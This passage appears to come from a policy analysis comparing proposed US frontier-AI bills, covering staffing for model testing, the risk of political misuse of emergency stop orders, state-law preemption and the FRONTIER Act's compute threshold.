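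The proposals in Congress have not solved the staffing problem. The June science committee draft would authorise $20 million a year and let the new testing centre hire up to 15 experts at special rates of pay. In the example above, those 15 could staff only two reviews at once, though the centre could also hire people on ordinary terms. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the regulator first licensed one with room for new work, so the duty would never begin if no licensed verifier ever had room.

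### Political misuse of a stop order

A power to halt dangerous models could also let officials punish a company they disliked or favour its rivals. Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, would appoint the regulator's head and would have to consult that person before issuing an emergency order, but wouldn't need their agreement. Technical staff therefore couldn't prevent an order they thought was mistaken.

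The text contains protections that Anthropic didn't have in June. A final order would have to include an explanation of its factual basis, a timetable and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary would also have to prepare a technical assessment, but only if the department had already published relevant methods, so a Secretary could avoid this duty by publishing none. Congress could close that gap by requiring an assessment in every case, with a short extension when the danger was too urgent to wait for one.

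These protections will work only if officials can't avoid them. If the Commerce Department can still send export control letters, an official who finds the new procedure inconvenient may use a letter instead. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), senators asked the administration which legal powers it intended to use to restrict models and which officials would decide. A good statute would specify both the powers and the officials.

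Congress could also limit the power too much. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

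The best compromise is probably a temporary order that takes effect immediately, followed by a decision within days after the company has replied. The Transportation Department proposed something similar for cars in 2014. An official could still misuse such an order, but would soon have to defend it.

### The bills compared

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Sponsors from both parties released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

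A dash in the table marks a point that Hashim and colleagues don't cover in their comparison.

| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private verifiers, licensed by the regulator and hired by developers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verifiers |
| Who can block release | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Federal government | Commerce Secretary | Federal government, by withholding approval |
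| If the tester is late | Release can go ahead, since it doesn't depend on an assessment | – | Release probably waits, since testing comes first | Release probably waits, since it needs approval |
| When the powers begin | Main rules due within 180 days, and yearly audits after a year | – | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | – |
| Whether state laws survive | No, it would override frontier AI laws in three states | Yes, if stronger | Yes, if stronger | Yes, if stronger |

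Evidence from earlier regulators gives the least support to the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before any advanced model's release and so depends most on reliable tests and enough testers. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could learn much more than outside verifiers who visit occasionally, but 18 months is a long time to wait for them when models improve so quickly. Congress could let evaluators into companies sooner and set detailed safety standards later, because an evaluator can report a serious problem before anyone has agreed what a model must do to pass.

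The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Representative Scott Peters praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to a patchwork of state laws in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte). A September Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

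Uniform rules would save developers from meeting different technical demands in each state. But if federal leaders were unwilling to use their powers, states could not act in their place the way California did when it suspended Cruise's permits. In her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections. That approach costs developers relatively little if states mostly ask for reports, but considerably more if several require their own tests.

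The July text would also leave the new regulator without the power to lower the bill's computing threshold. The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and the regulator could write a rule only to raise that number. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the rule-writing power as narrow. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the regulator would have to ask Congress for the power to cover them.
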